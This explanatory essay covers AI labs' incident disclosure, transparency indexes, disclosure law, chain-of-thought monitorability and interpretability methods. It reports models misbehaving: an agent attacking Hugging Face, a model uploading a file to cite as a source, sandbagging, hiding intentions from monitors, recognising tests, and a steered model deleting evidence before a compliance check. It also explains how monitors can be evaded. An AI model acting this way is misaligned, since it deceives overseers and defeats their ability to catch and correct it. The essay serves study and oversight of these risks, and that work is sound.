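On 16 September, OpenAI announced a new policy in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. It admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", in a statement reproduced in The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models*. Any employee can now flag an incident for review. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within 12, but it set no timetable for complex ones, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*.

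Varghese reports in *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* that the Hugging Face attack would have counted as complex. The Medicare breach presumably counts as complex too, because it affected a third party. The policy therefore sets its firmest deadlines for the least serious cases, although OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice of complex ones as soon as it can. Delaying some public reports is reasonable, because details of an unfixed security flaw could help attackers, but this doesn't justify delaying a private warning to the owner. OpenAI should have a short deadline for telling victims, whatever it decides about telling the public.

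OpenAI published six reports along with the policy. In one case from October 2025, a model couldn't find the information it needed, so it uploaded a file to the internet and tried to cite the file as a source. The public learned of this eleven months later. Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot have also reported incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

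OpenAI warned that its reports don't show how often its models misbehave. The reports also depend on how hard the company looks for incidents. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach in a review covering billions of agent runs, and a company that hadn't done such a review would have had nothing to disclose. A long list of incidents may therefore reflect good monitoring as well as a badly behaved model. Companies could make the lists easier to compare by also reporting how many runs they checked.

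### What the two indexes measure

The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including information sharing, which has its own grade. Seven outside experts did the grading, using evidence the institute collected.

| Company | Overall grade | Overall score (maximum 4.3) | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B+ |
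| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | D- |

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) focused on the finding that the largest companies had weakened earlier commitments. The grades also show that a company can publish information about its work without being safe. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received their best grade for information sharing and their worst for existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The reviewers thought these companies told the public a fair amount but had no credible plan for controlling such AI.

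The institute's campaigning affects what it measures. Under information sharing, a company gets credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement organised by the institute. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Endorsing it shows agreement with the institute more than openness. A company also gets credit for answering the institute's survey, which is easier to defend because the institute publishes the answers.

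Reviewers could weight the indicators as they liked, and not all of them graded every area. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much they disagreed. It also gives OpenAI a C in its main table and a C+ in its discussion of the results, for the same score of 2.28. Different weights probably wouldn't close the gap between Anthropic and xAI, but it would be unwise to read much into the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

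The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and often can't tell poor practice from poor disclosure. Its evidence ends on 3 June, before the Medicare breach and the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI's B- for information sharing doesn't take either into account.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build their models, how the models behave and how people use them. The average was 40, down from 58 in the 2024 edition, though the questions and the companies had changed. xAI scored 14 because it shared nothing about its training data, its models' risks or its steps to reduce them, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

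IBM scored highest in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, with 95, although its models are less capable than those of the leading labs. It sells mainly to other businesses, and the four companies that do so were far more open than the rest. On questions about the data, labour and computing behind a model, they scored about five times as many points on average. Business customers may demand this information before they buy. A high score can therefore reflect commercial pressure, or a model with few dangerous abilities to report, as well as concern for safety.

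The two indexes measure different conduct. Google, OpenAI and Meta wrote reports on their own models for the Stanford index, while the researchers had to compile Anthropic's themselves, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*. Yet Anthropic leads the Future of Life Institute's ranking for information sharing. The models in the Stanford index, such as o3 and Grok 3, are well behind those on sale now. Stanford HAI concluded that how much a company discloses depends mostly on its own priorities, because the industry has no common incentive to be open.

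### What the law requires

Lawmakers have begun to limit that choice. Developers can use the European Union's Code of Practice to show that they are complying with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign must send the EU's AI Office a safety report on each of their most capable models, with their reasons for going ahead with the model, their risk analysis and any outside assessments. They must also keep records for at least ten years and explain every change to their frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary. Signing is voluntary. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, but both must still comply with the Act.

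Much of this information goes to a regulator rather than the public. A regulator can see details that a company would not publish, but everyone else has to trust the regulator to read them carefully and act on them.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires more public disclosure. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report summarizing its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. It must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or tell an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

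The Californian law would have required xAI to publish a report when it launched Grok 4. The Medicare breach, in which an agent read health statistics and file names, probably doesn't count as a critical safety incident under the law. The definition mostly covers death, injury and catastrophic harm, along with cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Even if OpenAI had been required to report the breach, the report would have gone to California, not to the Australian agency whose portal had the flaw.

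### What a lab has reason to keep back

Companies reserve the right to withhold some information. OpenAI's framework allows redactions for security or proprietary reasons, and xAI's allows them to protect public safety, national security or intellectual property.

Some secrecy is plainly justified. Heron's developer shouldn't publish the prompts that get past its classifier, at least until it fixes the classifier. If it published its test questions, future models could train on them and the test would lose its value. A full account of its training methods might let a less careful rival build the same model.

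These reasons don't cover everything companies withhold. Google left the names of its outside testers out of the Gemini 2.5 Pro report, then gave TIME three of them: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. Google probably would not have given the names to a magazine if they had been a security risk or a valuable secret. Attackers also seem unlikely to benefit from knowing the date of a test, or that a company's leaders overruled its safety advisers.

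Companies can share information that needs to stay secret with a government or an outside assessor in confidence. Under its framework, Google DeepMind aims to inform the authorities when a model reaches one of the framework's thresholds. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI's April 2025 framework contained no written requirement to notify any outside body in that situation. Confidential sharing does little for independent researchers, but it largely answers the objection that disclosure would expose secrets.

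### Whether transparency is enough

Some people would make transparency the whole standard. Experts disagree about where thresholds should be, and a law that fixed one might be out of date within a year. A duty to disclose avoids that problem, costs little, and lets customers, researchers and lawmakers put pressure on a company that behaves badly. The Grok 4 dispute gives this some support, since xAI produced a model card within six weeks of the criticism and has published cards for later models, though it may have intended to do so anyway.

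But suppose Heron's developer published an honest system card, reporting both the model's help to novices and the breach of its classifier, and then released the model the next morning. The developer would have been fully transparent, and the public would be no safer. xAI's framework comes close to permitting this because, under it, the benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks identified by a benchmark. OpenAI disclosed how readily GPT-5.6-Cyber carried out advanced cyber requests, but it protected the public by restricting who could use the model.

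Disclosure is also useful only if someone can respond to it. A customer who dislikes a system card can buy from another company. The Australian agency was not OpenAI's customer and had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. By the time it learned of the breach, it could only repair the flaw. Outsiders also often can't tell whether a disclosure is true or complete, which is the main argument for independent audits.

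A transparency rule is still worth having because without one outsiders can't tell whether a company is following any other rule. It could require a system card by the day of release, the names of outside testers and the dates of their work, and a private warning to any victim within days of discovery. None of this would reveal much to an attacker or a competitor. Someone would still have to decide which test results should prevent a release.

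## Can a model's written reasoning show that it is safe?

Test results and incident reports describe what a model did, and its chain of thought can help explain why. Without the agents' written reasoning, for example, the attack on Hugging Face might have looked like an ordinary theft of answers.

A chain of thought can be strong evidence of misconduct, but it is weaker evidence of safety, because a model can do harm without writing about it.

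### How one model reads another's reasoning

The monitor is usually a second language model. It receives the first model's chain of thought, often with its commands and their results, and a question such as whether the first model is trying to cheat. If the answer is worrying enough, the system alerts a person.

The monitor can be less capable than the model it checks. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to monitor o3-mini, a stronger reasoning model, on programming tasks where o3-mini could earn a reward by cheating. They found that reading the chain of thought could work far better than looking only at actions and outputs. If Heron, the invented model, edited a test to make its faulty program pass, the edit alone might look like routine maintenance.

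After the activation probes in OpenAI's system, reviewer models examine the reasoning and tool use, and other agents can read the full transcript to decide whether a person should step in, Business Today reported. In September 2026, a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

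Models' design gives a technical reason to expect their written reasoning to be informative. A model has a fixed number of layers. If a problem needs more consecutive steps than they allow, the model can write down an intermediate result and read it back, as a person does with long multiplication on paper. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk he gave while at OpenAI, Korbak (2025) argued that this limit forces models to put their reasoning into words when a task is difficult. He added that models struggled to leave information out when told to.

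A model can do an easy task, such as deleting a database with one command, without writing out any reasoning. The absence of suspicious reasoning is therefore better evidence against a long, complicated scheme than against a short, harmful act.

### Why most alarms can be false

Serious misconduct by models is rare, so even a good monitor can have the same problem with false alarms as the misuse classifiers. In an invented example, a developer monitors 1,000,000 runs, and 100 of them involve serious misconduct. The monitor catches 95 per cent of the bad runs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others:

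true alarms = 100 × 0.95 = 95

false alarms = 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

Fewer than 1 per cent of the 10,094 alarms are real. Checking them all at ten minutes each would take staff almost 1,700 hours. The monitor would also miss five bad runs.

The developer could send every alarm to a second monitor. If that monitor had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones would remain. That is a manageable number, but the system would miss about ten bad runs instead of five. In practice, the second monitor would probably remove fewer false alarms than this, because two models that read the same text often make the same mistakes.

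A run that raises no alarm is still safer than average. Overall, one run in 10,000 is bad, compared with about one in 198,000 of those the first monitor clears. But this calculation assumes the monitor catches 95 per cent of whatever misconduct occurs. A developer can measure that rate on misconduct it knows how to stage, but must guess how well it applies to other misconduct.

### How training can spoil the evidence

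A developer that finds bad intentions in a chain of thought might want to train them away. Baker and colleagues tried this by including the monitor's verdict in the model's reward. A little of this training produced more capable and better-behaved models. With too much, the models still cheated at a significant rate but learned to leave their intentions out of the text, so a developer would no longer be warned by reading it.

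OpenAI therefore tries not to reward or punish what its models write in their chains of thought. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, explains that if training rewards only the result, the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad idea while it works towards that result. The company therefore has to leave objectionable reasoning alone even when it would be easy to train away.

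Models can also leave things out without any such pressure. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent.

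These figures are low, but using a hint takes almost no reasoning, so the models had little need to write about it. The experiment is good evidence that a chain of thought can be incomplete. It doesn't show that a model could carry out a long plan without mentioning it, or that the models meant to hide anything.

### Measuring what a monitor can detect

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. OpenAI's researchers consider this standard too strict. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The model's written reasoning is incomplete, but any monitor that knows basic arithmetic can follow it. Conversely, a complete account in French is useless to a monitor that can't read French.

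Guan, Wang and colleagues care about monitorability, which depends on both the text and the reader. Their 2025 paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, measured it with three types of test.

| Type of test | What the researchers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Change the prompt, check whether the model's behaviour changes, and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the model | Tell the model that it won't be deployed if it shows advanced knowledge of cybersecurity |
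| Process | Set a problem with only a few possible solutions, and ask the monitor which steps the model took | A maths problem that requires a particular theorem |
| Outcome-property | Set a task where they can verify some property of the result, and ask the monitor to predict it | A programming task that the model can pass only by cheating |

They score each test with a measure called g-mean²:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

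The true positive rate is how often the monitor flags cases that have the property, and the true negative rate is how often it clears cases that don't. A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0.

The score doesn't depend on how common misconduct is, so it is useful for comparing two models when one misbehaves more often than the other. The researchers rejected F1, a standard measure, because it changes with the mix of cases. But a monitor with a high score can still be impractical. The monitor in the invented example would score 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.94, although more than 99 per cent of its alarms would be false.

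In 2025 Guan and colleagues found most leading models "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable". Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did much better than those that saw only actions and final answers, and longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. Reinforcement learning made no material difference to monitorability on average, although monitorability fell on some tasks the models could do with less reasoning.

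They also found that a smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power overall. Customers who want speed and low prices push companies toward models that reason briefly and are harder to monitor.

Small changes in these scores can be misleading. On one test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, monitorability seemed to fall late in a training run. Guan and colleagues later concluded that the model had mostly stopped sandbagging by then. Many of its wrong answers were ordinary mistakes, so there was no motive for the monitor to find. The researchers changed their method to exclude such cases.

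### A position the labs shared

In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and other organisations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). They called monitoring models' written reasoning imperfect but promising, and recommended that companies invest in it alongside other safety methods. They warned that monitorability might be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. The paper left each company to decide how much weight to give that effect.

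By that November, Korbak was describing four threats to monitorability. Models might drift away from readable English, developers might train on the chain of thought directly, other training might affect it indirectly, or models might start to reason in hidden numbers instead of words.

In March 2026, OpenAI published encouraging results in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. But GPT-6 Astra, released six months later, had much less trouble controlling its chain of thought.

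### Better behaved and harder to monitor

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol in most of the company's misconduct tests but was substantially harder to monitor through its chain of thought. The UK AI Security Institute produced the figures in the last row of the table, and OpenAI produced the rest.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
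| Misaligned outcomes in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with instructions on when to ask the user for approval | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Flags for serious misconduct in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Coding tasks in which the reasoning showed awareness of a test | 2.8% | 9.6% |
| Obeyed an instruction about how to write its reasoning (750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
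| Length of maths problem it could solve half the time without written reasoning, in human working time | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The office tests covered mistakes such as unauthorised purchases and leaked data, in situations that OpenAI had deliberately made confusing. When the models relied on their own judgement, Astra made these mistakes at less than a fifth of Sol's rate. The gap was smaller when the models were given the approval instructions, which customers' agents get by default.

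The coding result is harder to interpret because OpenAI identified misconduct by reading the chain of thought, and Astra's tends to be shorter and less informative. Some of the fall from 73 flags to 34 could therefore be due to misconduct that the monitor missed. Awareness of the test doesn't seem to explain the difference, because Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer flags when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed such awareness. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. Apollo Research found test awareness in about half of Astra's samples at the highest reasoning setting, and concluded that the low rates of misconduct in its own tests were not substantial evidence either way.

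Most of the loss in monitorability came from short or nearly empty chains of thought that left out information the monitor needed. The gap with Sol mostly closed when Astra wrote more, but not in every test. On some health questions, a patient's stated opinion influenced Astra's answers, while Astra's reasoning gave seemingly independent reasons for them. When OpenAI told the models to avoid detection, Astra succeeded more often than Sol, though this appears to have happened mainly on tasks that needed little written reasoning.

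Researchers call a model's ability to follow instructions about its chain of thought "controllability". In one test, OpenAI told the models to alternate capital and small letters throughout their reasoning. GPT-5.5 discussed the instruction at length and then broke it, while Astra followed it and still solved the problem. A model with this much control over its written reasoning might also be able to leave out incriminating thoughts.

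The institute's result on unwritten reasoning may matter more. If a model can solve, without writing anything, math problems that take a person half an hour, the technical argument for trusting its written reasoning applies to fewer tasks. The institute cautioned that the half-hour figure may be too high, because some of the problems could have been in Astra's training data.

### What is known about Astra's architecture

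Around the time of Astra's release, The Information reported that OpenAI had used a technique called recurrent depth, or looped transformers. The technique lets a model pass the same text through some of its layers more than once before it produces the next token. Fortune (2026) explained that it applied to part of the model and could make the model cheaper to run. Safety researchers feared that OpenAI had begun to build models that reason in "neuralese", a nickname for long reasoning in hidden numbers that people can't read.

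The public evidence doesn't support that reading. A few hours after the report, Pachocki wrote that the depth of computation in Astra was "within a factor of two of GPT-4" (quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*). Astra also still writes a chain of thought. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, pointed out that reusing layers doesn't by itself suppress this text. It adds hidden computation before each token, which may reduce how much the model needs to write, but a larger model with more layers would have the same effect.

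A measure called opaque serial depth helps to separate a small change of this kind from a large one. It counts the longest series of consecutive steps that a model can take without passing through something people can read, such as a written word. In an invented example, three models each have 100 layers and write 1,000 tokens:

- An ordinary model has an opaque depth of 100, because any longer chain of steps has to pass through a token that the model has written.
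- A looped model that runs 40 of its layers twice has a depth of 140.
- A model that feeds its full hidden state directly into its work on the next token could reach 100 × 1,000 = 100,000.

Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a version of this measure and recommends tracking it. Redwood found that the measure separates today's designs, even when heavily scaled up, from designs that can reason in hidden numbers throughout a long text. If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra is much closer to the looped model in the example than to the last model.

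Depth may not capture everything that changed. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes a test in which, without written reasoning, Astra could solve problems about four times as long as Sol could and seven times as long as GPT-4 could. By those figures, the length of problem a model could solve had less than doubled between GPT-4 and Sol. One possible explanation for Astra's jump is that it carries hidden results from one token to the next through its stored memory of earlier text, which would make its true depth much greater. Pachocki's statement rules this out only if OpenAI counts such links towards depth. Better training could also have helped Astra do more with a similar depth.

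OpenAI's own documents don't rule out that Astra's architecture affected its monitorability. In the system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain the rise in controllability, which is a narrower claim than saying they had no effect on monitorability. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought. So people who described Astra as a neuralese model were wrong on the available evidence, but its architecture shouldn't be treated as irrelevant.

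### A method that is getting weaker

Pachocki had called chain-of-thought monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking how its models behave in new situations. In *An Alien Mind*, published three days after Astra's release, he wrote that the company's ability to rely on it was "progressively diminishing". None of his three reasons depends on looped layers.

Models now mix their reasoning with communication to people, other models and tools. OpenAI has to supervise much of that communication, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. Models are also becoming better at reasoning about their own reasoning. Better pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns to predict text, also lets them do more without writing anything down.

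The November study mostly supports this account. OpenAI's researchers used unwritten reasoning and controllability as indirect signs of monitorability. Base models that predict text more accurately were better at unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase controllability. According to Inc. Russia, the researchers called both signs imperfect and stressed that control over the text doesn't prove an intention to deceive. Still, they expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

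This problem is more serious than a single bad design choice because OpenAI could remove looped layers from its next model, but it can't easily give up better pretraining, which is much of what makes a new model worth building. Pachocki hopes researchers can improve the monitoring, partly by combining it with methods that read a model's internal activations.

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had co-written *Chain of Thought Monitorability* and were leading advocates of preserving monitorability. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that they had been raising concerns about whether the reasoning of OpenAI's models would remain readable. OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information and denied that their safety concerns played any part in the dismissals. The three dispute the company's account,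 and outsiders cannot easily tell who is right.

### Who gets to read the reasoning

OpenAI has hidden its models' full chains of thought from users since its first reasoning model, o1-preview. Pachocki explains that the main aim was to protect the text from pressure to clean it up, since the company would have more reason to train out anything offensive or embarrassing if customers could read it. A secondary aim was to stop rivals from using the text to train their own models.

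The policy may well protect monitorability, but it leaves outsiders dependent on OpenAI for access. Apollo could read Astra's reasoning for two of its three days of testing. It could not read Sol's, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of tests with that of the older GPT-5.5. The UK AI Security Institute wanted to use the summaries that OpenAI provides in place of the full text, but found that up to 80 per cent of them were missing in long cyber tests. A lab could solve most of this problem by giving outside assessors the full text in confidence, which would create no pressure to make it presentable to the public.

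### Three possible rules

Safety researchers broadly agree that losing readable reasoning would be bad, but they disagree about what labs should promise. In summer 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, started a discussion of the options in *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*.

Labs could ban training on the chain of thought. The experiment by Baker and colleagues is a good argument for this rule, which requires no new technology. But the rule is hard to define, because training on a model's answers or messages may also change how it reasons. Some researchers also think that rewarding clear, complete reasoning, which a ban would forbid, could make models easier to monitor. A lab can also break the rule by accident, as Anthropic has acknowledged doing. And if OpenAI is right that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning, a ban would not have prevented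 the decline.

Another option is to ban architectures that allow long hidden reasoning. One commenter argued that such a rule could be mathematically precise, and that a lab could check a design against it before paying for training. But if the limit were set to catch only neuralese, a model like Astra would probably pass. The rule also wouldn't stop ordinary models from doing more reasoning without writing it out as they improve.

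Hubinger prefers a rule about results. Labs would use a model internally only if it failed to complete difficult sabotage tasks undetected by a monitor, even when testers did their best to help it succeed. The monitor could use any method the lab uses in practice, including interpretability. If the model completed the tasks undetected, the lab could improve its monitoring or undo whatever had made the model harder to read. He argues that people who disagree about the value of the chain of thought could all accept this rule, since anyone who believes another method works as well would only have to demonstrate it.

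A commenter who favoured an architectural ban replied that the test would come too late, after a lab had spent heavily on the model and wanted to use it. Staff would argue about whether the testers had tried hard enough, or whether a small repair had fixed the problem, and the pressure would always be to go ahead. The tests would also cover only the kinds of sabotage that researchers had thought of, whereas people who read chains of thought sometimes notice things they weren't looking for.

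Hubinger answered that clear evidence of harm makes it easier to get a new technique removed from the next model. The commenter doubted that the evidence would arrive in time, because a new architecture might do little damage at first but speed up the rate at which later generations become harder to monitor. Researchers would need several generations to notice this, and by then the lab might depend on the architecture.

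The rules can be combined, as the same commenter suggested. A limit on hidden depth would prevent the most drastic change before anyone spent money on it, and a test of results would cover gradual losses of monitorability from other causes. Astra is a good reason to include the test, because its monitorability fell far even though, according to OpenAI, its depth stayed close to GPT-4's. The test wouldn't help if the monitor were switched off, as it was for the model that broke into Hugging Face, so labs would also have to promise to run the monitor they tested.

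### What the labs have promised

OpenAI has made the most specific promises. In April 2026, Guan and colleagues wrote that the company would report monitorability results in the system cards of its future frontier reasoning models, as long as such monitoring remained an important part of its safety strategy. OpenAI also aims to avoid strong direct pressure on the chain of thought. It released some of its tests so that rivals could report comparable results.

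In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind proposed automated monitoring of a model's explicit reasoning as a first safeguard against deception. It accepted that other measures might be necessary once models could reason effectively in ways that nobody could monitor. At Anthropic, Hubinger considers monitorability essential to the argument in current risk reports that models can't yet carry out sophisticated sabotage unnoticed. Researchers from both companies signed the 2025 paper, but their signatures didn't bind their employers. A year later, Hubinger was still suggesting that the labs make a joint statement.

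In the Astra system card, OpenAI also promises that for future models it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. It does not state the limit, so outsiders can't tell how close Astra is to it.

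## Can looking inside a model show that it is safe?

As models' written reasoning becomes a poorer guide to what they will do, OpenAI's chief scientist hopes to supplement it with methods that read their activations. These methods have an advantage because a model can leave a plan out of its chain of thought but can't carry it out without computing something. Its developer can record every number in that computation, but working out what the numbers mean is hard.

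### How a probe works

Activations are the lists of numbers that a model passes from layer to layer, with one list for each token. Each layer adjusts each list using information from earlier tokens. In a large model, each list contains thousands of numbers, and no programmer decided what any of them should stand for.

The detectors called probes can be very simple. Suppose that Heron's activations had only three numbers, and that its developer averages them over known break-in attempts and over ordinary runs:

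break-in runs: (3, 1, 2)

ordinary runs: (1, 2, 2)

One easy way to build a probe is to use the difference between the averages, which is (2, −1, 0), as a set of weights:

score = 2 × first number − 1 × second number + 0 × third number

The average break-in run scores 5 and the average ordinary run scores 0, so the developer sets the alarm at 2.5. A new run with activations of (2.5, 1.5, 4) scores 3.5 and sets off the alarm. Its third number is unusually high, but that doesn't affect the probe's score because the third number didn't differ between the two groups.

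A probe takes so little computing that a company can run it on everything its models do. But it only detects whatever distinguished the two sets of examples it was trained on. If every break-in example involved a password, the probe may be detecting passwords rather than break-ins. A probe can also pick up information in the activations that has no effect on what the model does next.

### Sparse autoencoders and steering

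A developer needs to know what to look for before it can build a probe. A list of everything the model represents would be more useful, but individual numbers in the activations rarely correspond to a single concept. As Amodei explains in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), models mix many concepts in the same numbers, which lets them represent more concepts than they have numbers.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network designed to undo this mixing. It represents each activation as a combination of a few items, called features, from a very long list, then rebuilds the original activation from that combination. Researchers call it "sparse" because they train it to use few features while still rebuilding the activation accurately. To find out what a feature means, a person or another model reads the passages where it is most active and suggests a label. One feature that Anthropic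 found seemed to represent music genres that express discontent.

Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case Anthropic had found at most about 3 per cent of those in Sonnet.

Neither tool shows whether a signal affects the model's behavior. Researchers test this by steering, which means adding a feature to the activations or subtracting it while the model is running, and seeing whether the model behaves differently. When Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

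Researchers can also steer a model without a sparse autoencoder. They can give it the sentence "The following is a fictional scenario", then the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional", and subtract one set of activations from the other to get a direction that roughly represents the difference between fiction and reality. They still have to apply that direction strongly enough to have an effect, but not so strongly that the model produces nonsense.

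### A brain scan or one layer among several

Amodei hoped that tools like these would lead to an "MRI scan" for AI, with a high chance of finding a model's tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses in its safeguards. He wrote in April 2025 that Anthropic aimed for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He was more cautious about the full scan, which he would bet on within five to ten years. He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027, so by his estimates the models that most needed the scan could be built years before it was ready.

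Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's work on the internals of language models, wrote in May 2025 that he doubted any current approach would reliably detect deception in AI far more capable than people. He had once accepted the usual argument for interpretability, that a deceptive model could fake its answers much more easily than its internal reasoning. He came to think that people were being strict about the flaws of behavioural tests while overlooking equally serious flaws in interpretability. The tools miss things, researchers have no known correct answers to check the results against, and a capable model might learn to compute in ways the tools can't read. He still wanted to use interpretability, but as one imperfect safeguard among several, such as monitoring the chain of thought.

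His team's experience was consistent with this view. The team had reported weak results from using sparse autoencoders for practical tasks. It later adopted what it called a pragmatic programme, choosing methods by whether they help with a specific safety problem rather than trying to explain a whole model.

OpenAI also tried training models to be easier to interpret. In November 2025 it described small models trained so that most of their internal connections were zero, which let researchers trace how the remaining ones produced a result. These models were far weaker than the ones OpenAI sells, so the work doesn't yet help anyone understand Astra.

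Amodei and Nanda agreed that the interpretability tools of 2025 were unreliable and that companies should use them with other methods, but they disagreed about how good the tools could become. That matters for safety standards because a scan could be a condition of release if it were reliable, but otherwise it can only add to other evidence.

### The search for a planted objective

Anthropic tested its tools in 2025 with an auditing game. One group of researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective, and four other teams tried to find out what was wrong with it.

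*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a model with a planted objective. Researchers trained it on the idea that reward models, which score answers during training, have certain fixed biases, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate or answers that recommend bottled water. The model learned to satisfy these biases while concealing that it was doing so. For example, it might add chocolate to a banana bread recipe when the user hadn't asked for it.

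Three of the four teams found the objective. Amodei says some of them made good use of interpretability tools. The team that failed could only exchange messages with the model, like an ordinary customer.

This is a good argument for giving auditors more than customer access. It is weaker evidence for interpretability, because the successful teams also had the model's training data and could search it for the source of the odd behaviour. They also knew that something was wrong, whereas an auditor examining a new commercial model doesn't know whether there is anything to find and has to decide when to stop looking.

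### Does the model behave well only because it is being tested?

Anthropic has made regular use of steering to study evaluation awareness, which a model doesn't always mention in its chain of thought.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes an attempt to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, Anthropic had found that features for ideas such as "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training. Researchers subtracted several of these features, and directions such as the one for fiction and reality, while the model worked through scenarios staged to tempt it to misbehave. In one, it could delete evidence of its own misconduct before a compliance check.

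| Test | How often the model said it was being tested | Misaligned actions, no steering | Misaligned actions, awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged temptations (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0 | At most 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | At most a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

The figures for suppressed awareness come from the signals that had the most effect. Suppressing most of the others led to misaligned actions in 1 to 5 per cent of the staged temptations, or in none. Subtracting ten random features also produced no misaligned actions, so the misbehaviour wasn't simply a result of damage to the model.

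Even when steering suppressed its awareness of being tested, Sonnet 4.5 did no worse than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11 per cent of the staged temptations and over 40 per cent of the sabotage tests. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, but that the model had also improved in ways unrelated to that recognition. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, from partway through training, supports both conclusions. It was more sensitive to the steering, and in some cases misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4 when steered.

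In the compliance check example, the model refused to delete the files and didn't mention a test. When researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested, it deleted them. This suggests it had recognised the test without mentioning it. But it also skipped its usual discussion of whether to delete the files, so the suppression may have impaired its reasoning.

The same features were much less useful for predicting behaviour. Across 1,000 responses from the earlier version, they only weakly distinguished good behaviour from bad when the model hadn't mentioned a test. They would be a poor way to detect bad behaviour, even though suppressing them sometimes changed what the model did.

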